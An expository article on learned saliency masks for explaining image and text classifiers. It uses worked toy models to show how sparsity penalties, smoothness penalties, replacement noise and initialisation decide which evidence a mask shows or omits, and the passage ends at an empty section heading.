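# Learned saliency masks: how sparsity penalties and replacement noise shape what they show

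## What a learned saliency mask is and what it claims to show

A learned saliency mask is a way of explaining one output of a machine-learning model by hiding parts of the input. The mask assigns each component of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a document, a number between 0 and 1. A component with the value 1 is left unchanged, while one with the value 0 is replaced by something meant to be uninformative. An optimisation procedure searches for these numbers by running the model on masked versions of the input. The goal is either a mask that hides nearly everything but preserves the output, or one that hides very little but severely disrupts the output. People read the resulting mask as showing which parts of the input are the evidence for the output.

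The model is usually a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns a score for each class. In most neural networks, a final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. We write f_c(x) for the probability of class c. If the model gives a photograph a probability of 0.97 for "robin", a saliency map should show which parts of the photograph led to that probability. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes the aim as identifying the regions of an image that the model uses to produce its output.

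Earlier saliency maps relied on the gradient, which measures how fast f_c changes when each pixel changes slightly. Fong and Vedaldi point out that this fails even for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Its gradient is the list of those weights, so it is the same for every image. Deleting a pixel avoids the problem because the effect depends on the pixel's value as well as its weight.

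*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places learned masks in a family of 26 methods that simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the changes. Some remove one patch at a time and score each patch separately. A learned mask is found by searching over combinations of pixels, so it can identify pixels that matter only together.

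### Building the objective

Learning a saliency mask starts with a composite input, m·x + (1−m)·η, where m is the mask, x is the original input and η is the replacement. The multiplication is componentwise, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.3 becomes 30% original and 70% replacement. The replacement can be a constant colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the image or another input, and the choice considerably affects what the mask shows.

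Text must be represented as numbers before a mask can scale it, since a word can't be partly kept. *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks* (Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues, 2017) masks a bag of words, a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs in the document, whose counts can shrink by any fraction. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) masks the embedding, the vector of numbers that a neural network first converts each token into. Multiplying that vector by 0.25 shortens it without changing its direction, which amounts to using the zero vector as the replacement.

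The next component is an output loss, which measures how masking affected the output. This can be −log f_c of the composite input, which falls as the class probability rises. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses this loss with a random background. Grimm and colleagues instead compare the complete outputs on the original and composite inputs, typically with the same loss that trained the model. A loss based only on f_c keeps falling if the masked image makes the model more confident than the original did, whereas a comparison is meant to be lowest where the two outputs agree.

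If the only loss is on the output, the best way to preserve the output is to keep the whole image. The sparsity penalty prevents this by adding λ times the size of the kept part to the loss. *Extremal Contours* (2025), which fits a single smooth outline to each image, explains that at the optimum, a small increase in area lowers the output loss by about λ times that increase. λ therefore sets the trade-off between area and output loss. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that nobody can say what the right trade-off is, because model response, mask area and mask regularity have no common unit. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal images, imposes a hard limit on size instead of a penalty.

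If every pixel has its own free mask value, the optimiser can also arrange those values into a faint pattern that changes the output whatever the picture shows. A smoothness penalty called total variation (TV) discourages such patterns by adding the differences between neighbouring mask values to the loss. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* uses absolute differences, others square them, and Fong and Vedaldi cube them.

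Finally, a single replacement may happen to support the class or to damage it, so many methods average over replacements drawn at random. The whole objective for a mask that preserves the output is then to minimise over m

E_η[ L( f(m·x + (1−m)·η), f(x) ) ] + λ·mean(m) + γ·TV(m)

where L is the output loss, E_η is the average over draws of η, and λ and γ set the two penalties. Few papers use exactly this form. Grimm and colleagues have no TV term and use the opposite convention, with a mask A = 1−m that is near 1 where noise replaces the input. They subtract β·mean(A). Since −β·mean(A) equals β·mean(m) − β, and a constant does not move the minimum, this is the same sparsity penalty with λ = β.

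### Preservation and deletion

Fong and Vedaldi set out two games. Write Φ(x; m) for the composite input and ‖m‖₁ for the sum of the mask values. The preservation objective is to minimise

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m))

which finds the smallest kept part that maintains the class probability. The deletion objective is to minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

which finds the smallest removed part that destroys it. In deletion the interesting region is the one where m is near 0, so Fong and Vedaldi display 1−m. A reader who mixes up the conventions will take the background for the evidence.

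Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, gave the two targets names that are still used. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that on its own allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is a small piece of one seal's face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is far larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals.

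Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that does both jobs, and minimise

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f_c(Φ(x; m)) + λ₃·f_c(Φ(x; 1−m))^λ₄

The logarithm term is small when the kept region supports the class. The last term swaps the kept and replaced regions, so it is small when the rest of the image does not support the class. With an exponent λ₄ below 1, the loss still pushes down probabilities that are already low.

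### Why sufficient and necessary evidence differ

A toy model shows exactly how preservation and deletion differ. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, the output to explain is 1 at the input (1, 1), and the replacement is 0, so the composite input is (m₁, m₂). Preservation minimises λ(m₁ + m₂) − m₁m₂. This expression is linear in each mask value, so the minimum lies at a corner where both values are 0 or 1. The objective is 2λ − 1 if the mask keeps both inputs, λ if it keeps one, and 0 if it keeps neither, so for λ below ½ the mask keeps both. Deletion minimises λ(2 − m₁ − m₂) + m₁m₂. This objective is 1 if the mask removes nothing, λ if it removes one input, and 2λ if it removes both, so for any λ between 0 and 1 the mask removes only one input.

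Both masks are correct, because the two inputs together are enough to produce the output and removing either one destroys it. But someone who reads the deletion mask as a list of what the model uses will miss an input that matters just as much as the one shown. Which input is missing depends on where the optimiser started. If the inputs are redundant, so that the model needs only one of them, the preservation mask shows one input and the deletion mask shows both.

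*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity in general terms for a set S of features. S is ε-sufficient if, when all the other features are replaced with random draws from a reference distribution, the model's average output lies within ε of its original output. S is ε-necessary if, when S is replaced in the same way and the other features are kept, the average output lies within ε of the output the model gives when every feature is replaced. "Necessary" is a slightly odd word for this, since the definition tests whether the remaining features are uninformative, and S can pass while containing features that play no part. The penalty on size pushes such features out of S.

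The same paper proves that a sufficient set S and a necessary set N must overlap if S stays sufficient however many features are added to it and ε is less than half the gap between the original and uninformative outputs. If S and N shared no feature, everything outside N would include S, so keeping everything outside N would leave the output within ε of the original. Because N is necessary, the same output would also be within ε of the uninformative one. The original and uninformative outputs would then be at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the condition on ε. S and N can still differ, and a real classifier may not meet the condition on S, since restoring more of a picture can lower a class score.

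An output is not a sufficient cause of its own necessary causes, so causal necessity and sufficiency are not converses. This differs from propositional logic, where *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that they are: if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x.

Each claim also holds only for a particular replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also uses the product function to show this, with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. At (1, 1), the two inputs get equal credit if the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the reference is (1, 0). The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong, because each measures the change from a different reference.

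### One mask, or a network that makes masks

There are two ways to carry out the search. The first, used by Fong and Vedaldi, optimises a new mask for each image, by default with 300 steps of gradient descent. Fitting each mask to a single image is the method's appeal, but Dabkowski and Gal object that such masks overfit the image and need heavy smoothing to prevent artefacts.

Their own solution is a masking network, a second neural network that takes an input and a class and outputs the mask in one pass. They train it on 250,000 images to minimise the combined objective, and the trained network processes more than a hundred images per second. Grimm and colleagues offer both a masking network, which they call a Latent Attention Network, and a one-input version that replaces the network with a trainable array of the same shape as the input. Berman and colleagues train a masking network on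 DNA sequences and keep the weights of the explained model frozen.

A masking network minimises its objective on average over a dataset. It can learn rules that work for most inputs but fail on some, because rare failures add little to the average. A mask optimised for one input is scored on that input alone. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains the masking network and the classifier together. The classifier then adapts to masked inputs, so the masks do not explain a pre-existing model.

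### Faithfulness and good looks

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which evaluations often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was right.

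Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented example to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes another kind of saliency map, instead calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing methods. Jacovi and Goldberg's position is much stronger for learned masks, because the smoothness penalty produces tidy regions by design, which makes tidiness weak evidence about the model. A mask that covers the object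 is also weak evidence, since a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and a faithful mask would then include the road. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is unattainable and want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which seems right for a summary as coarse as a mask.

The usual automatic test comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). A deletion curve plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels replaced with a constant value, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. A good explanation makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Insertion uses blur because an oval patch of pixels restored to a plain canvas can look like a balloon to the classifier, a problem blur mostly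 avoids. Deletion uses a constant value because a good classifier can fill in the detail missing from a small blurred patch using its surroundings. The curves therefore also depend on the choice of replacement, which is one of several criticisms of them.

Such tests are harder to interpret for a learned mask, because the optimisation that produces it already hides parts of the input and measures the output. A good score on a similar test with a similar replacement shows that the optimisation worked, but it provides little evidence about inputs whose omission doesn't affect the objective. Grimm and colleagues encountered this problem with their document classifier, where hiding a word set its count to zero. They remark that this choice gave "more visually appealing" masks but did not penalise the masking network for ignoring important words from other classes. Here, a model uses an input if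 changing it, with the rest held fixed, can change the output, so a model can use a word's absence. Whether a mask can leave out an input that the model uses without scoring worse on its own objective depends on the sparsity penalty, the smoothness penalty and the replacement.

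## How a penalty on mask size decides which evidence is shown

The sparsity penalty increases the loss for every input that a mask keeps. An input can therefore be missing from a mask because the model doesn't use it, or because the model uses it but keeping it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the rest of the loss. The finished mask looks the same in both cases.

Let S be the set of inputs that a preservation mask keeps, and L(S) the output loss when everything outside S takes its replacement value. The objective is L(S) + λ|S|, where |S| is the number of kept inputs. Dropping input i saves λ and raises the output loss by L(S without i) − L(S). If S is the best set, no such change can pay, so every kept input satisfies

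L(S without i) − L(S) ≥ λ

and restoring any input outside S would lower the output loss by at most λ. If mask values can lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is λ times their sum, known as an L1 penalty, the same comparison applies to small changes in each value.

Because the rule tests inputs one at a time, it can discard a lot of evidence in small pieces. Suppose an image has 100 background pixels, and dropping any one of them adds 0.01 to −log p, whichever others the mask keeps. With λ = 0.02, the penalty for keeping each pixel is larger than the increase from dropping it, so the best mask drops all 100. This adds 1.0 to −log p, which lowers a class probability of 0.9 to 0.33. The mask would therefore show no background even though the model relies on it heavily.

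### When either of two inputs is enough

Redundant inputs disappear for a different reason. Take a model with two inputs and the class probability

p = σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 2)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both inputs are 1 and the replacement is 0. The probability is 0.998 with both inputs, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.119 with neither.

With the output loss −log p, a binary preservation mask has an objective value of 0.002 + 2λ if it keeps both inputs, 0.127 + λ if it keeps one, and 2.127 if it keeps none. The best mask keeps both for λ below about 0.124, one for λ between 0.124 and 2.0, and none above that. In the middle range, which covers most values anyone would try, the mask gives one input a 1 and the other a 0, but the formula treats them identically, so the objective doesn't determine which one to keep.

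Continuous masks don't remove this arbitrariness. Only the sum s = m₁ + m₂ enters the objective, which becomes −log σ(4s − 2) + λs. Setting its derivative to zero gives p = 1 − λ/4, where p = σ(4s − 2). At λ = 0.4, p = 0.9 and s ≈ 1.05. The mask (1, 0.05), which shows the first input fully and almost hides the second, therefore has the same objective value as (0.525, 0.525), which shows both at about half strength. So does every mask between them.

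The starting point determines which of these masks the search finds. The gradients for m₁ and m₂ are equal, so plain gradient descent preserves the difference between them until one reaches 0 or 1. A search that starts at (1, 1) ends at (0.525, 0.525), and one that starts at (0.8, 0.2) ends near (0.82, 0.22).

On the same model, deletion instead shows either all the evidence or none. It minimises p plus λ for each removed input. This total is 0.998 with nothing removed, 0.881 + λ with one input removed and 0.119 + 2λ with both removed. Removing exactly one is never the best option. The mask removes both when λ is below about 0.44 and neither when λ is above that.

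However, for λ between 0.117 and 0.44, removing either input alone makes the objective worse, even though removing both makes it better. A search that changes one input at a time will therefore never find the solution. Gradient descent from the intact input gets stuck at any λ above about 0.01, because the probability is so close to 1 that small changes barely move it.

The two objectives swap strengths when the model needs both inputs, as in the earlier example of a product. Changing the constant from −2 to −6 makes this model need both, with a probability of 0.881 for both inputs and only 0.119 for one.

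| Model | Preservation mask keeps | Deletion mask removes |
|---|---|---|
| One input nearly enough: σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 2) | both for λ below 0.12, one up to 2.0, none above | both for λ below 0.44, none above |
| Both inputs needed: σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 6) | both for λ below 2.0, one up to 3.9, none above | both for λ below 0.12, one up to 0.76, none above |

The values of λ in the two columns are not comparable, because one objective uses −log p and the other uses p. Someone explaining an unfamiliar model won't know which row applies, so it is worth running both objectives.

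In practice, people often choose between deletion and preservation masks by eye. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, judge that deletion gives better heat maps. They argue that an image always contains some positive evidence to delete, whereas on a difficult image with a low class score, it may be hard to raise the score with a preservation mask without introducing artefacts. This is a sensible argument about optimisation, but it doesn't address which inputs the mask leaves out.

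### What changing the weight does in practice

Grimm and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in an appendix, with masks for individual photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, at several values of β (their name for λ). They explain that with a low β the mask hides so little that reproducing the output is too easy and nearly every pixel counts as important, while with a high β it hides so much that reproducing the output may be impossible. The appendix includes no measurements and no rule for choosing a value in between.

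They repeat the experiment on larger ImageNet photographs and find much richer patterns of contours, which they attribute to the larger images and to having 1,000 classes instead of ten. They also change the replacement from other training images to random colours, which may have contributed to the richer contours.

A similar problem affects Grimm and colleagues' comparison of masking networks with masks fitted to a single image. They find that the single-image masks follow the subject of each photograph more closely, and suggest this is because one mask is easier to optimise than a whole network. But according to the appendix, they used β = 50 for the single-image masks and 5 or 7 for the CIFAR-10 masking network. By the threshold rule, the higher penalty alone would remove weaker evidence and leave a tighter mask.

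The penalty weight β also means different things in different papers. Grimm and colleagues penalize the mean of the mask, so the penalty per input is β divided by the number of inputs. In their experiment on handwritten digits, β = 5 over 784 pixels gives about 0.0064 per pixel. Doubling the height and width of the image with the same β would cut that to a quarter, and the mask would then keep much weaker evidence.

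Fong and Vedaldi penalize the sum instead, and have to adjust λ by hand when the mask changes size. When they mask the internal layers of the image classifier VGG-16, they use λ = 0.00005 for a layer of 112 × 112 positions and 0.01 for one of 7 × 7. The penalty per position is 200 times larger for the smaller layer, but the penalty for masking the whole layer only falls from 0.63 to 0.49. Deletion can lower a probability by at most 1, so if the penalty for masking the whole layer were much larger than 1, it would rule out large masks whatever the model computes.

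### Fixing the area instead of the price

Fong and colleagues avoid the trade-off by choosing the area in advance. For a given fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size that maximizes the class score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest at which the score reaches a chosen level Φ₀. They call the result an extremal perturbation. In their main experiments, Φ₀ is the score of the intact image and a takes one of six values between 5% and 80%.

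Gradient descent needs some way to hold the area in place. Fong and colleagues sort the n mask values from smallest to largest and compare them with a template of (1 − a)n zeros followed by an ones. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − template‖²

This penalty still has a weight, but they make it as large as they can without causing numerical problems. Any sufficiently large weight forces the mask to fit the template, so the exact value has little effect on the result.

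Fixing the mask's area makes masks comparable across images, or across models on the same image, because a 10% mask always covers a tenth of the image, while the area produced by λ = 0.01 varies. Varying the area also shows what the model relies on most. At 5% the masks pick out details such as a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and at 20% they cover more of the object.

The template also removes the tie between bright and dimmed masks. In the two-input example with a = ½, the template is (0, 1). After sorting, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) match it exactly, while (0.5, 0.5) has the same sum but a penalty of 0.5. The choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is still arbitrary.

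Φ₀ then partly determines how much evidence the mask shows, as λ did before. In the first model, one input alone gives 88% of the full output, measured as a probability. If Φ₀ is 85% of the full output, the smallest adequate mask contains one input, and if Φ₀ is 90%, it contains both. Requiring the full score, as Fong and colleagues do, seems safe because any evidence that raises the score should then appear.

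A mask can preserve the class score and still leave out important evidence, because images also contain evidence against the class. Suppose the score is 2a + 2b + 2c − 2d and all four features have the value 1, so the full score is 4. A mask that hides d can reach 4 with any two of a, b and c, so it leaves out both the counter-evidence and a third supporting feature that is as important as the two it shows. Something like this happens in real images. In a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

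They also found that larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, which they take as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, they tested only areas smaller than the one at which the mask first matches the full image's score, so the test stops before restoring counter-evidence would lower the score.

Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask describes a whole family of masks, since no smaller mask reaches Φ₀. That follows if the search finds the true optimum among smooth masks, which gradient descent can't guarantee. Even the true optimum rules out only smaller masks, so another mask of the same size elsewhere in the image might also reach Φ₀.

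### Several masks that pass the same test

If many masks are equally good, it makes sense to look for more than one. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of inputs that keeps the model's output at or above a threshold τ when every other input takes its replacement value. The paper's algorithm, which doesn't use gradients, replaces inputs one at a time, always choosing the one whose replacement lowers the output least, until all are replaced. It then restores inputs in reverse order until the output reaches τ, and the restored inputs form the first subset. The algorithm keeps that subset replaced and repeats the process on the rest, stopping when the remaining inputs can no longer bring the output to τ.

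On the first two-input model, this procedure returns two subsets of one input each when τ = 0.85, and a single subset containing both inputs when τ = 0.9. Carter and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally for two idealised kinds of model. If the output is the maximum of several functions of separate groups of inputs, each of which reaches τ on its own, the algorithm returns every group separately. If the output is the minimum of those functions, it returns one subset that combines all the groups. A single preservation mask would show only one group in the first case, with no indication that the others existed.

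How often this matters depends on the model and the data. In a beer review that a neural network rated highly for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets of words, each enough on its own to produce a high rating. But when they applied the method to networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, they generally found only one such subset per sequence.

Their collections can also omit inputs the model uses. The subsets can't overlap, so if {A, B} and {A, C} are both sufficient, finding the first makes A unavailable for the second, and C is left out even though the model can use it. For models that apply an increasing function to a weighted sum, Carter and colleagues prove that no subset contains an input that lowers the output relative to its replacement. They call a collection complete if hiding all the inputs in it reverses the decision, which is a weaker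 condition than including every input the model uses.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of VGGNet's confidence in its prediction. About 80% of images had such a set with ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. Heat maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and I-GOS, which optimises a mask, identified sets that small for only about 50% of images.

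Shitole and colleagues conclude that an image has about two sufficient sets with no patch in common, and about five if sets may share one patch, but their figures don't fully agree. With the widest search and no shared patches, the average in one table is 1.87 sets per image and the most common number is two, while in another table 79% of images have exactly one. In the second table, 18% of images have two or more sets with no shared patches, and 31% have between two and five when sets may share one patch. The more cautious reading is that images with several sufficient sets are common, but perhaps not typical.

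Showing the alternatives seems to help people. Shitole and colleagues arrange the sufficient sets in a graph that also shows how confidence falls as patches disappear. They asked participants which of two partly covered versions of an image the classifier would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that accuracy rose from an average of 57% to 86% with these graphs, on images that had several explanations. With Grad-CAM and I-GOS, accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower than with no explanation. The task favours the graphs because they display the classifier's confidence on other partly hidden versions of the same image. Still, it tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than whether they like an explanation.

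### Where the search starts

Most methods return only one mask, so when several masks satisfy the objective equally well, the starting point can determine which one is shown. Fong and Vedaldi tried starting with random values and with every mask value at 0, 0.5 or 1, but got the best results from a circle in the centre of the image. For deletion, they used the smallest circle whose removal suppresses the class score by at least 99%, and for preservation, the smallest one that maintains at least 99% of the score. They blurred the circle's edge before starting the optimisation.

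For deletion, this deals with the problem in the two-input example, where a search that starts from the intact input never moves. It also assumes that the evidence is near the middle. If a photograph shows one robin in the centre and another near the edge, and either is enough, a preservation search starts with the central robin in the mask and the other outside it. The penalty does not push the search to switch. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so the masks will tend to look right whichever robin the model relied on.

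Fong and colleagues later started from a mask that keeps everything, which doesn't favour any location. In a symmetrical problem, their area constraint still forces the mask to keep only one of two equal regions, and small numerical differences determine which.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the starting set matters for methods that search over image regions without gradients. The usual greedy search adds one region at a time, choosing whichever raises the class score most. It can miss regions that matter only in combination, so its first ten picks may not be the best set of ten. Gu, Wang and colleagues instead sample many sets of a fixed size k, keep those with the highest scores, and make the regions in them more likely to be sampled in the next round.

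Starting the greedy search from a set found this way changes the resulting ranking and its scores. For one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the area under the insertion curve rises from 0.843 to 0.868 on one set of ImageNet images. For the classifier ResNet-101, it rises from 0.841 to 0.848. But the area under ResNet-101's deletion curve, where lower is better, also rises, from 0.130 to 0.142. This is probably because the search scored only how well the kept regions preserved the output, and a mask that is better at preservation isn't necessarily better at deletion.

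These comparisons use the same model and image, so the differences come entirely from the search. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling makes their masks vary slightly between runs, and that k still has to be chosen in advance.

### A target for the spread of mask values

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* raises another objection to the L1 penalty, that a mask can keep the penalty low by dimming the image uniformly. A mask value of 0.3 everywhere gets the same penalty as keeping 30% of the pixels and hiding the rest, but it doesn't select anything.

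The two-input model shows that the penalty can favour dimming inputs when the model's output has nearly levelled off. At λ = 0.1, the best binary mask keeps both inputs at full strength, but the best continuous mask has a sum of only 1.42, so a search from (1, 1) dims both to about 0.71. Restoring them to full strength would increase the penalty by more than the small gain in output would offset. The penalty may favour dimming more strongly in this method, which trains the classifier alongside the masking network, because the classifier can learn to recognise faint images.

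The method instead specifies how the mask values should be distributed. For each mask, it calculates the mean and variance of the pixel values and finds the beta distribution that matches them. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1 and can concentrate near both ends. The penalty measures how far this fitted distribution is from a target, Beta(0.2, 0.5), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

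The target has a mean of 0.29. About half of its values lie below 0.1 and a tenth lie above 0.9, so nearly two fifths lie in between. The method allows for these intermediate values as soft edges around the selected regions. A uniformly dimmed mask can match the mean but has no variance, so its penalty is large. Like the sorted template, the penalty depends only on how many pixels take each value, not on where they are.

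The masking network works with a ResNet-18 classifier, and the replacement is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. Besides the sparsity penalty, the training objective includes a smoothness term, classification losses on the masked and full images, and a consistency term that keeps the classifier's internal representations of the two images close. All five terms have equal weight. An experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, removes them in turn.

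| Terms in the objective | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on masked images | Area under insertion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 75.00% | 75.03% | 27.81 |
| All except sparsity | 74.92% | 74.92% | 27.35 |
| All except smoothness | 74.60% | 67.33% | 58.88 |
| All except consistency | 72.98% | 65.26% | 59.16 |
| All except masked classification | 72.63% | 61.26% | 58.61 |
| All five | 73.81% | 67.19% | 61.06 |

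Without the sparsity penalty, the masks are almost uniformly white. They hide almost nothing, so accuracy is the same on masked and full images. They also barely rank the pixels, so the insertion score is only 27.35. Adding the penalty raises it to 61.06, so the method needs some sparsity penalty, but the experiment doesn't include a version with an L1 penalty. The objection about dimming is sound in principle, but the paper doesn't measure how much of a problem it is or whether the beta target does better.

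The accuracy columns are more informative about omitted evidence. With all five terms, the classifier gets 73.81% of full images right and 67.19% of masked ones. So it classifies at least 6.6% of the test images correctly in full but incorrectly when masked. Those masks omit something the full prediction depended on. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy is 69.76% on full images and 68.02% on masked ones.

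Results with altered backgrounds support the same conclusion. In the paper's test on ImageNet objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, the classifier's accuracy is 59.97% on masked images and 57.31% on full ones. The masks improve accuracy by hiding some of the misleading scenery, so the scenery was affecting the predictions on full images.

Fixing the distribution of mask values can work poorly when much of an image is empty. The paper reports that in ultrasound scans of the abdomen and pelvis, the large black background satisfied the sparsity penalty, and the masks often retained the whole central part of the scan. Low mask values on the black pixels were enough to meet the target, so the penalty did not push the network to select among regions of tissue. A fixed area has the same weakness, because a 30% mask can keep the entire scan if the scan occupies 30% of the frame. A per-pixel penalty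 still applies to all the tissue a mask retains, however much black surrounds it. The paper suggests tuning the sparsity target for each task, which brings back the kind of arbitrary choice that area constraints were meant to remove.

The paper says its masks identify features sufficient for a prediction, and it warns against reading them as a complete account of the model's decision. It suggests comparing the masked and full predictions. If they disagree, information outside the mask probably contributed to the full prediction and is worth examining. If they agree, the paper correctly takes this as strong evidence that the highlighted regions are sufficient, but agreement doesn't show that the model ignored the hidden regions. In the first two-input model, a mask that keeps one input leaves the probability at 0.881, well above one half, so the masked and full predictions agree even though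 the hidden input has the same weight as the visible one.

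## What smooth and coarse masks prevent and what they hide

The sparsity penalty depends on how much of the input a mask keeps, but not on where the kept pixels are, so the optimiser can keep scattered pixels that produce the right output without forming any recognisable part of the picture. Smoothness penalties and coarse masks make this harder. They also mean that showing some shapes of evidence incurs a higher penalty than showing others, so a mask can leave out evidence simply because it is thin or scattered.

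### How a mask can create its own evidence

Suppose a linear model sums one contribution from each of 50,000 pixels, and a positive total means "ship" while a negative one means "cat". In one photograph, 27,500 pixels contribute +0.01 and 22,500 contribute −0.01, so the total is +50 and the model answers "ship". If replaced pixels contribute nothing, a mask that keeps only 3,000 of the positive pixels gives a total of +30, but one that keeps only 3,000 of the negative pixels gives −30, an equally strong "cat".

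A mask with one value per pixel gives the optimiser similar freedom, even though neural networks aren't linear. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 mask values, and the gradient shows which way to move each one. Fong and Vedaldi found that optimising their deletion objective strongly tended to produce such patterns. In one photograph, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and introduced sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky. Replacing pixels with constant colours or noise caused this more readily than blurring them, because it creates sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi accept that these artefacts reveal something about the network, but they want to explain its behaviour on ordinary images.

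They use three countermeasures, which turn the deletion objective into

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σ‖∇m‖^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x shifted by τ; M)) ]

The middle term is total variation, where ∇m is the change in the mask between neighbouring positions and β is usually 3. The mask m has 28 × 28 values, and M is a blurred copy enlarged eightfold in each direction, so the optimiser adjusts 784 numbers instead of 50,176. The last term averages over random shifts of a few pixels, known as jitter, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment with the image no longer helps.

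To check the result, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the finished masks further, turned them into on–off masks and applied them to 5,000 images. The class scores fell quickly whether they replaced the selected regions with a constant, noise or blur. This is good evidence that the regions matter to the classifier and that the effect doesn't come from fine detail in the mask.

### What total variation charges for

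*Med-CAM* (2026), a method for medical images, uses the plain form of total variation:

TV(m) = Σ ( |m_{i,j} − m_{i+1,j}| + |m_{i,j} − m_{i,j+1}| )

For a mask of zeros and ones, total variation (TV) counts the pixel sides where a kept pixel meets a replaced one. Away from the image border, a 6 × 6 block of kept pixels has a TV of 24. If the same 36 pixels are scattered so that no two touch, all four sides of each pixel count and the TV is 144, six times as much. A straight line one pixel wide and 36 pixels long has a TV of 74.

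If γ is the weight on TV, adding a separate region to the mask lowers the total loss only if it reduces the output loss by more than λ times the region's area plus γ times the length of its outline. Suppose 100 pixels each lower the output loss by 0.01, for a total of 1.0, with λ = 0.005 and γ = 0.002. If the pixels form a 10 × 10 block, the penalty is 0.5 for area plus 0.08 for outline, so the mask includes them. If they are scattered, the outline penalty rises to 0.8 and the total penalty to 1.3, so the mask leaves them all out, even though the model relies on them equally in both cases.

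The same penalty can make a mask show pixels that the model ignores. If one pixel in the middle of the block has no effect on the output, dropping it lowers the total penalty by 0.005 but creates four new sides, which add 0.008, so the best mask keeps it.

Raising the differences to a power changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose the mask falls from 1 to 0 in four equal steps instead of one. The plain differences still add up to 1, but their cubes add up to only 0.0625. Plain TV thus penalises the length of an outline, while the cubed version favours blurred edges. Fong and Vedaldi wanted sharper masks for a test of locating whole objects, so they used squares instead of cubes and a higher sparsity weight.

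Small objects are at a disadvantage under any of these versions because they have more outline relative to their area. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the sparsity and TV penalties. The coarse grid probably contributes too, since each mask value covers 8 × 8 pixels even before blurring. However, their supplement includes some very small traffic lights on which the method works surprisingly well.

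Many recent methods still use a total variation (TV) penalty, mainly because people find the results easier to read. *EXP-CAM* (2025) notes that a minimal mask doesn't strictly need TV, but uses it because the sparsity penalty alone often leaves speckles that are "less interpretable". *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* uses it to reduce fine-grained noise in the mask while keeping the edges of regions coherent.

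### Completeness and soundness

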